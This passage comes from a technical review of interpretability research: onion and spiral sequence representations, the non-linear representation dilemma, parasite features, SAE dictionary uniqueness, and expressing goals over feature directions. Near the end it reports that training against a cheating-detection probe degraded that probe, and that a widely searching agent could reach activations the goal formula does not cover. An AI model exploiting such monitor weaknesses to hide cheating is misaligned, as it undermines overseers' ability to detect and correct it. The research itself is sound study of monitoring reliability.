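There are few follow-ups, and the only direct test appears to be *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied an LSTM that Dager and colleagues had trained to repeat the 30,000 most common English words, one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. It isolated each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the network's state before the phoneme from its state after it.

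The contributions shrank from the start of a word to its end, as the onion account predicts. They stayed the same size in untrained networks of the same design, so the shrinking was learned. But a phoneme's contribution also changed direction with its position. The directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues call this a spiral because the vector for a phoneme turns as it shrinks.

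The two accounts were compared by changing one phoneme in the stored word. In the spiral formula, the scale in each dimension decays exponentially, and a rotation by an angle proportional to the position then mixes the scales in pairs. The table shows how often the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | Real word into made-up word | Made-up word into real word |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 10% |
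| Subspace for each pair | 17% | 23% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility does not explain its better results. Its advantage is largest from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the scales are too similar to tell positions apart. When both the original and the edited word were real, the two formulas performed almost equally well, at 99.6% and 99.4%. Some of the remaining failures may have little to do with geometry, because many of the made-up words contained sound combinations that do not occur in English. When the team excluded words with unfamiliar three-phoneme sequences, the spiral edits succeeded 87% of the time.

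A spiral is intermediate between an onion and a set of separate directions. If each step turned the vector by 90 degrees into a new dimension, every position would have its own direction, which a linear probe could read. Momeni and colleagues, who have so far examined only one network, suggest testing whether the angle grows towards 90 degrees in larger ones. If it does, a single account would cover both small and large GRUs.

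The same team looked for the pattern in recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next shrank over the course of a word (a rank correlation of −0.38), and the trend remained when they compared only about equally predictable phonemes. This resembles the primacy gradient, an older theory of human memory in which earlier items in a list are more strongly active. The recordings don't show whether the brain uses these differences in size, and they contain too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation.

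#### State-space models and transformers

State-space models are recurrent designs that have returned to wide use because their memory does not grow with the length of the text. The closest result for them comes from Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*. Their networks receive a stream of numbers and must output the number that arrived $k$ steps earlier. When the recurrence is linear, the hidden state is

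$$h_t = \sum_{s} W_h^{\,s}\, W_x\, x_{t-s},$$

so an input that is $s$ steps old contributes along the vector $W_h^{\,s} W_x$. In a two-dimensional hidden state, training made these vectors shrink and rotate with age until old inputs spiralled into the origin. A simplified state-space model did the same when inputs were frequent. When they were rare, it moved the more recent inputs into a half of the plane that the output layer ignores, and brought each one round to the output direction when it was due.

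This network is built to add each input to its hidden state. The inputs are numbers of varying size, so a vector's length has to encode the input's value and can't be the only sign of its age. A pure onion representation, which marks age only by magnitude, would not distinguish a large old input from a small recent one. This may be why rotation matters more in this task than in the repeat task, where tokens are either present or absent. Sharma and colleagues did not test for onion representations.

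Sequence memories can be nonlinear in other ways. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes recurrent networks that hold two inputs in order and output them after a variable delay. The networks represent the inputs on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, whose curvature changes as they store and recall the inputs.

No published study seems to have looked for onion representations in a transformer, a full-sized state-space language model or a recurrent agent that acts in an environment. Transformers have access to the activations of earlier tokens, so they have less need to store a whole sequence in one vector. There is evidence that magnitude matters in some of them. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compares the effects of rotating the activations of Pythia models and changing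 their length, with the activations moved the same distance in both cases. At one setting, rotation increased the error in predicting text more than five times as much as changing the length did. On choosing between singular and plural verbs, however, changing the length lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points and rotation lowered it by 2.

Those experiments rescaled each activation as a whole, which leaves the relative sizes of its parts unchanged. An onion depends on these relative sizes, so the normalisation step in transformers, which rescales activations before each layer, would not destroy it either. Csordás and colleagues included such a step in their peeling probe, where it made training much faster.

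## What still identifies a feature once nonlinear maps are allowed

A linear probe almost never recovered the lists stored in the small recurrent networks, while a probe that peels nearly always did. To find features like these, researchers have to allow nonlinear readings of a network's activations. But a flexible enough reading can find almost any feature in almost any network, because it can compute the feature on its own. Researchers turned to interventions partly to guard against this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interventions have the same weakness.

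### Matching any algorithm to any network

Their theorem concerns causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the two have matching effects. An alignment map $\phi$ makes the translation possible. It is an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The rotation in distributed alignment search (DAS) is one example. With any such map, a swap between a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$ gives

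$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big[(I-\Pi)\,\phi(h_b) + \Pi\,\phi(h_s)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ selects the numbers that stand for the chosen variable. The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be a rotation, or even linear.

If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all texts can.
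2. No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network answers every unedited input correctly.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in models with very large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

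An absurd algorithm shows why the proof works. Suppose a network correctly answers questions like "four months from January". The algorithm first records whether the question has an even number of letters. It then counts the letters again and gives the right month if the record is correct, or the month half a year away if it is wrong. The record is always correct unless someone edits it, so the algorithm solves the task. If the network used this algorithm, copying the record from a question with an even number of letters to one with an odd number would move the answer by six months. Nobody would expect the network to work this way, but the theorem provides an alignment map under which it appears to.

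Since the inputs can be numbered and all have different activations, $\phi$ can give each input a serial number and repeat it, in some form, in every entry of the new list. Any variable, including the letter record, can then be computed from any single entry. Copying one entry from question 17 to question 52 produces a list that contains both serial numbers. No input produces this list, so $\phi^{-1}$ can send it to any activation not already in use. By the third assumption, some activation produces the month that the algorithm requires. Small changes to that activation leave the output the same, so there is always an unused activation nearby that produces the same month. The edited network therefore always gives the algorithm's answer, but only because $\phi^{-1}$ was chosen to send each mixed list to an activation that produces that answer.

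### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The proof assumes unlimited precision and complete knowledge of the network, so it does not show that training would find such a map. To test this, Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment, in which a small network judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original. With a nonlinear map built from ten invertible neural-network layers, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the choice of map.

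The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. But for one algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their nonlinear map was too small, because the object's identity seemed to be present in the activations.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It also matched the algorithm to the fully trained models with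 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less well than to their untrained versions. They tentatively suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the details the map needs harder to extract.

Untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. But that assumption matters only for unedited runs, in which the map must return the activation it started from. After a swap between two different inputs, the map can supply an answer the network could never have computed.

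The maps needed for a good match became simpler as training went on. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly tracking the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to put the variable in a form that simple maps can recover, but the eight-layer map's score doesn't reflect this change.

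Researchers who allow only linear maps assume from the start that networks store features linearly, but once they allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Restricting the map

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem since the 1960s. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that early theories counted a physical system as implementing a computation whenever some mapping matched the system's states and transitions to those of the computation. Several "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest using generalisation and prediction to approach the question of which mappings to admit.

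The results on Pythia show that an ordinary held-out test is not enough. The map scored perfectly on sentences it had not seen in training, but its IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. A map that had found the order of the names should have worked for any names, so this is good evidence that the map had partly memorised them. The copying experiments by Feucht and colleagues meet a much stricter standard, since subspaces copied from plain sums also worked in questions about months. But failure to generalise does not prove that a feature is spurious. Llama's arrangement of birth dates changes with the question, so a map fitted to one question could fail on another even if it was right about the first.

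A second proposal is to penalise complexity. Researchers who study probes had already tried this, for example by checking whether a probe could memorise random labels, or by counting the bits needed to describe it. They never agreed on how to trade accuracy against complexity. Sutter and colleagues measure IIA for maps of different depths but do not propose a penalty. A penalty would also need a measure of complexity that does not favour linear maps by definition. A rotation of a 64-dimensional hidden state has 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 free parameters. The onion edit for the same networks has 30 token vectors and four vectors for the scales, or 34 × 64 = 2,176 numbers. The two are about equally complex by this count, so a more flexible fit does not alone explain why the onion edit succeeded where rotations failed.

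The onion edit also illustrates a third approach, fixing the form of the map in advance. The circular probe for weekdays does this too, allowing only a linear map onto seven evenly spaced points. A fixed form can fail, and its failures are informative. The onion edit mostly failed when its scales could not decay exponentially, and the helix failed when fitted to numbers in random order. Neither form allows a lookup table like the one in the proof. The disadvantage is that researchers have to guess the form, and they found the onion only after two other hypotheses had failed.

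### Linear maps can also mislead

Fixing the form of the map is not enough to identify a feature, even if the form is linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes spurious features that arise when a map joins two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that controls the output.

Suppose an activation is $(g, n)$, where $g$ is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The network ignores $g$ and produces a plural verb only when $n$ is positive. All the subjects are singular, with $n = -1$. Now re-describe the activation with the invertible linear map

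$$(u, w) = (g,\ n - g).$$

A masculine sentence has $u = -1$ and $w = 0$. Copying $u = 1$ into it from a feminine sentence and undoing the map gives $(g, n) = (1, 1)$, so the verb becomes plural. Copying $u = -1$ from a masculine sentence into a feminine one gives $(-1, -3)$, so the verb stays singular. After swaps between the genders, the network therefore follows the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs", although the unedited network never does.

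*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. The researchers also found the gender rule in Pythia 1B, using maps that rotate the activation and then apply a linear map to only two of its dimensions.

A less obviously absurd case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. A published benchmark had proposed that the model has a variable for carrying a one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers could not find such a variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible maps. They then swept through the plane they had found with the map. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal,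 but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. Deleting the plane lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. This suggests, though not conclusively, that the model does not need the plane to add, since networks can compensate for deleted parts. It also agrees with Feucht and colleagues' account of the same model, in which a separate carry has no obvious role.

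The plot looked different for subject-verb number agreement, a genuine feature, because singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The weekday circle resembles this case more than the parasitic ones, because the edits move an activation to where prompts about the new day lie.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) restricts the map further, defining a layer's representation through linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. Such a limit should make parasite features harder to construct, since their maps often have to amplify a small difference until it crosses a threshold. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where a variable is represented in the network, so the correspondence between variables and parts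 of the network needs its own conditions.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one can show that a map is too powerful. With the eight-layer map, the trained and untrained versions of the largest Pythia model both scored nearly perfectly, so the trained model's score was no evidence that it had learned anything. With rotations, there was a clear gap between the two scores. But a parasite feature would probably pass this test too, because it depends on a direction that controls the output consistently, and an untrained model is unlikely to have such a direction for verbs. Passing the test therefore doesn't confirm that a feature is real.

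### When a vocabulary of directions is unique

All of these checks start with a feature that someone has proposed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask instead when the activations alone determine a network's features. They postulate that the representation of every input $x$ is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix whose $M$ columns are directions of length 1. The code $z(x)$ lists how strongly each feature is present. Its entries cannot be negative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

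$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If two codes gave the same activation, their difference would be such a vector with $Av = 0$, so the two codes must be equal. The activation therefore determines the code, though reading it may take a nonlinear decoder.

The uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that describes every activation exactly and meets the same kind of condition. No such dictionary can use fewer than $K$ features per input. If it has the same size and also uses at most $K$, it must be the same dictionary, possibly in a different order. If it is smaller, it must use at least $2K$ features on some input. For example, if 20 features are enough to describe any text, a dictionary with even one direction fewer needs at least 40 for some text.

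The theorem requires every set of $K$ features to occur together, in so many different proportions that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting codes. Mutually exclusive features, such as "mine", "yours" and "empty" for a square on the Othello board, break this condition because they never occur together. Features that are always either on or off also break it, because they produce only finitely many codes. The guarantee therefore does not cover many of the features that researchers study most often.

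#### Testing the theory with dictionaries of different sizes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different features, which Barez and colleagues list as a failure mode. To reconcile this with the idea that a network has a unique set of features, Peng and colleagues prove that an SAE that is too small still recovers the most common features, and that larger SAEs recover more. The result requires the right level of sparsity and features that do not always occur together. The share of the dictionary that the proof guarantees shrinks as the SAE grows, although SAEs did much better than this in simulations.

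They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the principal components of the same collections mostly shared none. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close, but formulas built on directions 45 degrees apart could give quite different values.

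The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear from medium-sized SAEs and return in large ones. With one entry for pets, an SAE learns a mixture of "pet", "cat" and "dog". With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no entry is active for both animals. With three, it can learn all three features separately. As predicted, the entry for words beginning with "a" disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned in the largest SAEs. It no longer disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more entries at once, so the sparsity limit was probably the cause.

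These results support stability more than those of Bhalla and colleagues, who found poor matches between SAEs of different designs. But all the SAEs here had the same design, so some of the agreement could come from a shared bias. Embedding models also produce one vector for a whole text, and the theory has not yet been tested in the same way on the internal activations of a language model.

#### Circles and onions under the same assumptions

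A continuous circle of activations cannot fit the postulate if it is centred on the origin, because it would contain both an activation $h$ and its opposite $-h$. If their codes are $z$ and $z'$, then $A(z + z') = 0$. But $z + z'$ is not zero and has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, which the condition on $A$ forbids. The circles in language models usually appear only after PCA has subtracted the average activation, so they need not be centred on the origin.

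The smaller weekday circles also matter for this condition. In the earlier weekday-circle example, the smallest eigenvalue was 0.30, so any combination of the seven day vectors is at least $\sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.55$ times as long as its list of coefficients. Seven separate day features therefore satisfy the condition among themselves. In the calendar plane alone, any three day vectors are linearly dependent, so the condition fails as soon as two features can be active together.

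Peng and colleagues also rebuilt a curved arrangement of dates from one-dimensional features. They gave one embedding model the 366 days of the year, kept only the strengths of twelve SAE entries related to months, and applied PCA to those strengths. This reproduced the kind of structure seen in the full embeddings without using the entries' directions. They chose the entries by inspection and did not test whether the model uses twelve separate features or a position on a curve. But the result agrees with Prieto and colleagues' argument that a circle need not contradict the linear representation hypothesis.

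An onion representation is harder to reconcile with the postulate. If each combination of token and position is a feature, a pure onion representation uses the same direction for "$b$ is in first place" and "$b$ is in second place". $A$ then has two identical columns, whose difference is zero, so the postulate fails. In trained networks, each dimension can decay at its own rate, so the columns are nearly parallel instead of identical, and $\gamma$ is small.

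One could instead treat the tokens themselves as the features. Every researcher might then find the same direction for $b$ and measure the same strength. But to learn where $b$ occurs in the list, they would still have to decode the digits of that strength, as in the two-dimensional example. The dictionary does not include a rule for decoding them.

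## What a goal written over linear directions can and cannot express

The simplest way to write a goal over directions is to give each one a weight and add up the projections. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are feature directions in some layer and $h$ is the activation there, the goal is

$$G(h) = w_1 (v_1 \cdot h) + \dots + w_n (v_n \cdot h) + c.$$

A positive weight means more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means less is better. The sum equals $(w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n)\cdot h + c$, so the goal ranks activations by their projection onto a single direction, however many features it lists. A longer list can still make the goal easier to understand.

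### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Reinforcement learning has long used the same form. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a machine to learn tasks such as driving by watching an expert, without being given a reward function. They assumed that the reward for a state $s$ is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists features such as "the car has just collided" or "the car is in the middle lane", each between 0 and 1, and $w$ gives their weights. The expected total discounted reward then depends only on the expected discounted total of each feature. A learner that nearly matches the expert's totals does nearly as well as the expert, even if it never finds the weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the method.

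A weighted sum treats each feature as a quantity that can be larger or smaller, with value rising or falling steadily as the quantity increases. Abbeel and Ng's example of "maintaining a reasonable speed" doesn't fit this form if the feature is speed, because the sum would be highest either at the highest possible speed or at a standstill. It does fit if the feature is "the speed is reasonable", because the nonlinear step is then part of computing the feature, before the weights are applied.

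Their experiments treated location in a similar way. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 regions and gave each region a feature equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, so a weighted sum of these features could express any pattern of rewards over regions. If the only features had been the horizontal and vertical coordinates, the best location would always have been on the edge of the grid.

What a weighted sum can express therefore depends on its features. Abbeel and Ng could choose their features, but someone describing a trained network has to work with the features it has. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) thought it unrealistic to assume that the features are known precisely, and showed that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm requires even the features' scales to be right.

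Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, use the linear form directly by projecting the final activation onto one direction in their last step. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the score easier to interpret by computing it as $\sum_i w_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of entry $i$ in an SAE and $w_i$ is its weight. One entry with a positive weight, for example, responds to calculations and programming. This reward is linear in the strengths but not in the activation, because the SAE keeps only the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

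### One peak on a circle

Place the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0. Within that plane, every linear function of a point at angle $\theta$ has the form

$$c + a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta = c + r\cos(\theta - \varphi).$$

A linear function's score over the days of the week follows a single wave with one peak, so the days that score above any threshold are always consecutive. There are 126 ways to divide the week into two non-empty groups, preferred and not preferred, and a linear function can produce only 42 of them. For example, it can favour Saturday and Sunday over the other days, but not Monday and Thursday.

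Suppose a goal gives Monday and Thursday a value of 1 and every other day 0. Counting days from Monday as $j = 0$, the linear function with the smallest squared error is

$$g(j) = \tfrac{2}{7} + \tfrac{2}{7}\Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{7} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi (j-3)}{7}\Big] \approx 0.286 + 0.127\cos\tfrac{2\pi (j-1.5)}{7}.$$

The fit peaks halfway between Monday and Thursday, so Tuesday and Wednesday score highest. The table compares it with the fit for a goal whose targets are Monday and Tuesday.

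| Day | Fit when the goal is Monday and Thursday | Fit when the goal is Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Tuesday | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Thursday | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Friday | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Saturday | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Sunday | 0.21 | 0.40 |

For two wanted days that are $d$ days apart, the fit explains a share

$$\frac{2 + 2\cos(2\pi d/7)}{5}$$

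of the variance in the goal. The numerator is the squared length of the sum of the two days' vectors. Monday and Tuesday point in similar directions, so the share is 65%. Monday and Thursday nearly cancel, and the share is 4%.

Abbeel and Ng allow for rewards that their features cannot express exactly. The learner then falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in any state. That guarantee is of little use here, because no linear function has a smaller largest error than one that scores every day 0.5. To keep the error below 0.5 on every day, a linear function would have to score Monday and Thursday above 0.5 and all the other days below it, which no single wave can do.

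### Adding more waves

One remedy is to let the goal be any function of the angle:

$$g(\theta) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\big(a_k\cos k\theta + b_k \sin k\theta\big).$$

This formula has seven adjustable numbers, enough to give the seven days any values. The extra waves can be computed from the point's existing coordinates, $x = \cos\theta$ and $y = \sin\theta$. For example, $\cos 2\theta = x^2 - y^2$ and $\cos 3\theta = x^3 - 3xy^2$. The goal is still a short formula in two coordinates, but no longer linear in them.

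| Waves in the formula | Divisions of the week it can produce (of 126) | Variance explained, Monday and Thursday | Variance explained, Monday and Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 42 | 4% | 65% |
| Two | 112 | 69% | 96% |
| Three | 126 | 100% | 100% |

Two waves are enough to rank the days correctly in the harder case. Monday and Thursday score 0.78, and the next highest days, Friday and Sunday, score 0.32.

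Applying thresholds to linear directions can also express a goal that favours Monday and Thursday. If $\theta$ is a day's angle from Monday, the function $\max(0, \cos\theta - 0.7)/0.3$ is 1 on Monday and 0 on every other day, because the cosine for Monday's neighbours is only 0.62. Adding the matching function for Thursday expresses the goal exactly. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, each dictionary entry was similarly active on only one arc. A reward of the kind that Zhang and colleagues built could therefore favour Monday and Thursday, even though each entry in its dictionary is a single direction.

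For networks with many curved features, Bhalla and colleagues offer a model that suggests a general form for goals. They write the activation as a sum $\sum_i f_i(m_i)$ over the features present, where $m_i$ is a point on the $i$-th representation manifold and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. The corresponding goal would be

$$G = \sum_i g_i(m_i),$$

where $g_i$ gives a value to every point on manifold $i$. If every manifold is a ray and every $g_i$ is proportional to distance along it, this reduces to a weighted sum. Otherwise each term needs a function where the linear form needs only a weight. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a case they can analyse rigorously and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

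### Seven points in a large space

There is a good reply to the argument about the circle: nothing confines a readout to the calendar plane. Let $x_j$ be the activation for day $j$ in the full space. A linear function that gives the days the values $y_1, \dots, y_7$ has to satisfy seven equations,

$$w \cdot x_j + c = y_j.$$

These equations have a solution for any choice of values if the seven points are in general position, meaning that no point lies in the flat subspace through the others. Six dimensions are enough, and language models have thousands. Word statistics also produce two smaller weekday circles outside the calendar plane, which supply the missing dimensions. The larger of these circles places Monday next to Thursday.

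Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, applies this idea to the weekday circle. The days as a group may need more than one dimension, but each particular day is a point that a linear function can separate from the rest. Vompa also shows that separating features this way can be cheap in a crowded space. Suppose $m$ features have random directions and a given set of $k$ is active. Ignoring noise, linear readouts recover every feature's strength to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if the number of dimensions satisfies

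$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

With a million features, 20 of them active, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 3,060 dimensions are enough. This requirement grows with the number of active features, $k$. Garg and colleagues derived a requirement that grows roughly with $k^2$, because they demanded that the same readouts work for every possible set of active features. This theorem does not cover day vectors, because they are not random, but the seven equations do not require random vectors.

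In Anthropic's 2024 note, Olah gave a further reason to take the reply seriously. Even when a feature looks clean in its first few principal components, the remaining ones may keep neighbouring values far enough apart for the network to distinguish them, rather than just adding noise. The smaller circles also seem large enough to use. With the illustrative day-to-day similarities used earlier to derive the circles, a readout for Monday and Thursday is only about 1.4 times as sensitive to random noise as one for Monday and Tuesday.

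A goal written as a linear function works less well for features with many possible values. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the curve representing character counts from 1 to 150 lies almost entirely in six dimensions. A linear function of six coordinates plus a constant has seven adjustable numbers, so it can assign scores independently to seven counts but not to all 150.

### A readout that exists and a readout the network uses

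The seven equations show that a linear readout for "Monday or Thursday" exists. They would show the same for every other set of days, including sets that don't affect the network's behaviour. A statement of the network's goal has to identify the readout that does affect its behaviour.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, build their training methods on this distinction. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. They measure reliance by comparing the model's output at an activation with its output at altered versions of that activation. They point out that an outside observer can see that a CV mentions gender, but finding out whether the score depends on it requires examining the model's own computation.

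The same kind of test could determine how a network that behaves differently on Mondays and Thursdays recognises those days. It might use a linear readout of all three weekday circles, or its later neurons might calculate the preference from the calendar plane alone. Researchers could take a sentence about Wednesday and change only its position in the calendar plane to Thursday's. The linear readout would then give −0.09, close to its value of 0 for Wednesday, because most of the information it uses is in the smaller circles. The calculation from the calendar plane would give 1, its value for Thursday.

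Engels and colleagues made similar edits for calendar questions. The edits succeeded in early layers with everything outside one plane set to its average, so the models did not need the smaller circles to tell which day a question was about. A network could still use those circles for other purposes, such as a preference between days.

### The second item of a list

More dimensions do not help with a pure onion representation, because a token contributes along the same direction wherever it occurs in the list. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the tokens are $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,1)$ and $c = (-1,0)$, and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. A goal in this example could be that the second item should be $c$.

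A linear function $w \cdot h$ gives each token $i$ a score $u_i$, the inner product of $w$ with that token's vector. The score of a whole list is then

$$u_{i_1} + 0.1\,u_{i_2} + 0.01\,u_{i_3}.$$

Let $D$ be the difference between the highest and lowest token scores. Changing the second item to $c$ can raise the total by at most $0.1D$, but changing the first item can lower it by $D$. Some list with $c$ in second place will therefore score below some list without it, unless all lists score the same. In either case, no threshold can separate the two groups. This holds for any number of dimensions and any $w$.

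Rewarding the direction of $c$ gives a score of −0.91 to the list $a, c, a$, which satisfies the goal, and 0.89 to $c, a, a$, which does not. A system that maximized this score and could place only one $c$ would put it first.

To state the goal correctly, one has to include the peeling procedure. Write $e_i$ for the vector of token $i$ and $s_1$ for the scale of the first position. The goal is satisfied when

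$$\arg\max_i\; e_i \cdot (h - s_1 e_t) = c, \qquad t = \arg\max_i\; e_i \cdot h.$$

In words, find the token that matches the state best, subtract it at the first scale, and check whether $c$ now matches best.

Csordás and colleagues describe a change of coordinates that includes this procedure. Their map turns the hidden state into a list of token vectors, one for each position, plus a remainder. In these coordinates, a goal about the second item depends linearly on the second vector. The map is only approximately invertible, because its probe sometimes decodes a list incorrectly.

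The decoding makes such a goal less robust than a linear one. Vompa notes that a small error in a linear code changes the result slightly, while an error in a code that relies on lookups can produce an unrelated result. For example, the list $a, c, a$ is stored as (0.91, 0). Adding 0.1 to the first coordinate changes the decoded second item from $c$ to $a$, so the goal goes from fully satisfied to completely unsatisfied.

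### Pushing on a linear goal

A linear goal has no best point in activation space, because its score keeps rising as the activation moves further along its direction. The score is limited only by the range of activations that the network produces. Projections differ in this way from the features that Abbeel and Ng used, which cannot exceed 1.

The circle of days shows how this can mislead. If we start at Monday and add a growing multiple of Thursday's vector, a multiple of 1 puts the point midway in angle between Tuesday and Wednesday, at 0.45 times the circle's radius. At 1.9, the point's projection onto Thursday's direction equals that of a real Thursday, but the point is nearly halfway back to Wednesday and slightly outside the circle. Larger multiples give a higher projection than any real day has. Wurgaft and colleagues saw the effect in behaviour when straight-line steering made a model's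 answers jump between days that are not neighbours.

Bhalla and colleagues use the same geometry to explain why steering with a single SAE entry is often ineffective or brittle. If an entry covers one patch of a curve, strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. A goal written over such entries could rank ordinary activations correctly and still be a poor target for steering.

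An agent that acts in the world can change its activations only indirectly, by bringing about situations that produce them, which keeps it closer to the activations the formula was fitted to. But an agent that searched widely enough could find unusual situations that produce extreme projections, where nobody has checked that the formula still describes the network's goal.

Training against a projection causes a different problem, because it changes the representation. Fel and colleagues trained image and language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to stop using or expressing particular concepts. In their account, the original linear readout can stop detecting a concept because the concept moves to another direction, disappears from the layer, or persists in a nonlinear code. A simple example of such a code is an activation $(s, sq)$, where $q$ is 1 or −1 depending on the concept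 and $s$ is a random sign. Each coordinate averages zero whatever the value of $q$, so no linear readout detects the concept, but the product of the two coordinates is $q$.

In most of the settings tested, a new linear probe fitted after training recovered the concept. The original probe also stayed largely reliable when training used its score only as a reward, without backpropagating through it. When training did backpropagate through the score to suppress cheating on tasks, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating, even though cheating had declined. A formula for a goal may therefore need refitting after any training that uses it.

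### Unstatable goals, richer terms or a new description

The goals in the circle and onion examples can both be written explicitly, so they are not evidence that some goals are impossible to state. A sum of waves expresses the goal about Monday and Thursday, and a peeling procedure expresses the one about the second item. Someone may still be unable to state a goal because they don't know which features the network has, but that can happen just as easily when every feature is a direction.

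The arguments support a more modest conclusion, that goals need richer terms than weighted projections, but only for a specified set of readouts. This conclusion holds for a preference between days if the network calculates that preference from the calendar plane alone. It also holds for a pure onion representation, without that condition, because no linear readout of the state can recover the stored information.

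The difference may also lie only in the description, since any of these goals becomes linear again with a suitable choice of features. Seven features, one for each day, would work for goals about days, and the slots in the onion coordinates would work for goals about list items. Sometimes the network computes such features itself, so a goal that is nonlinear at one point in a computation can be linear at a later one. A reward model that scored Mondays and Thursdays higher than other days would have to represent that preference linearly in its final layer, because its score is a projection of that layer's activation. Similarly, once a small recurrent network has repeated the first item of a list and removed it from its state, its linear output layer can decode the second.

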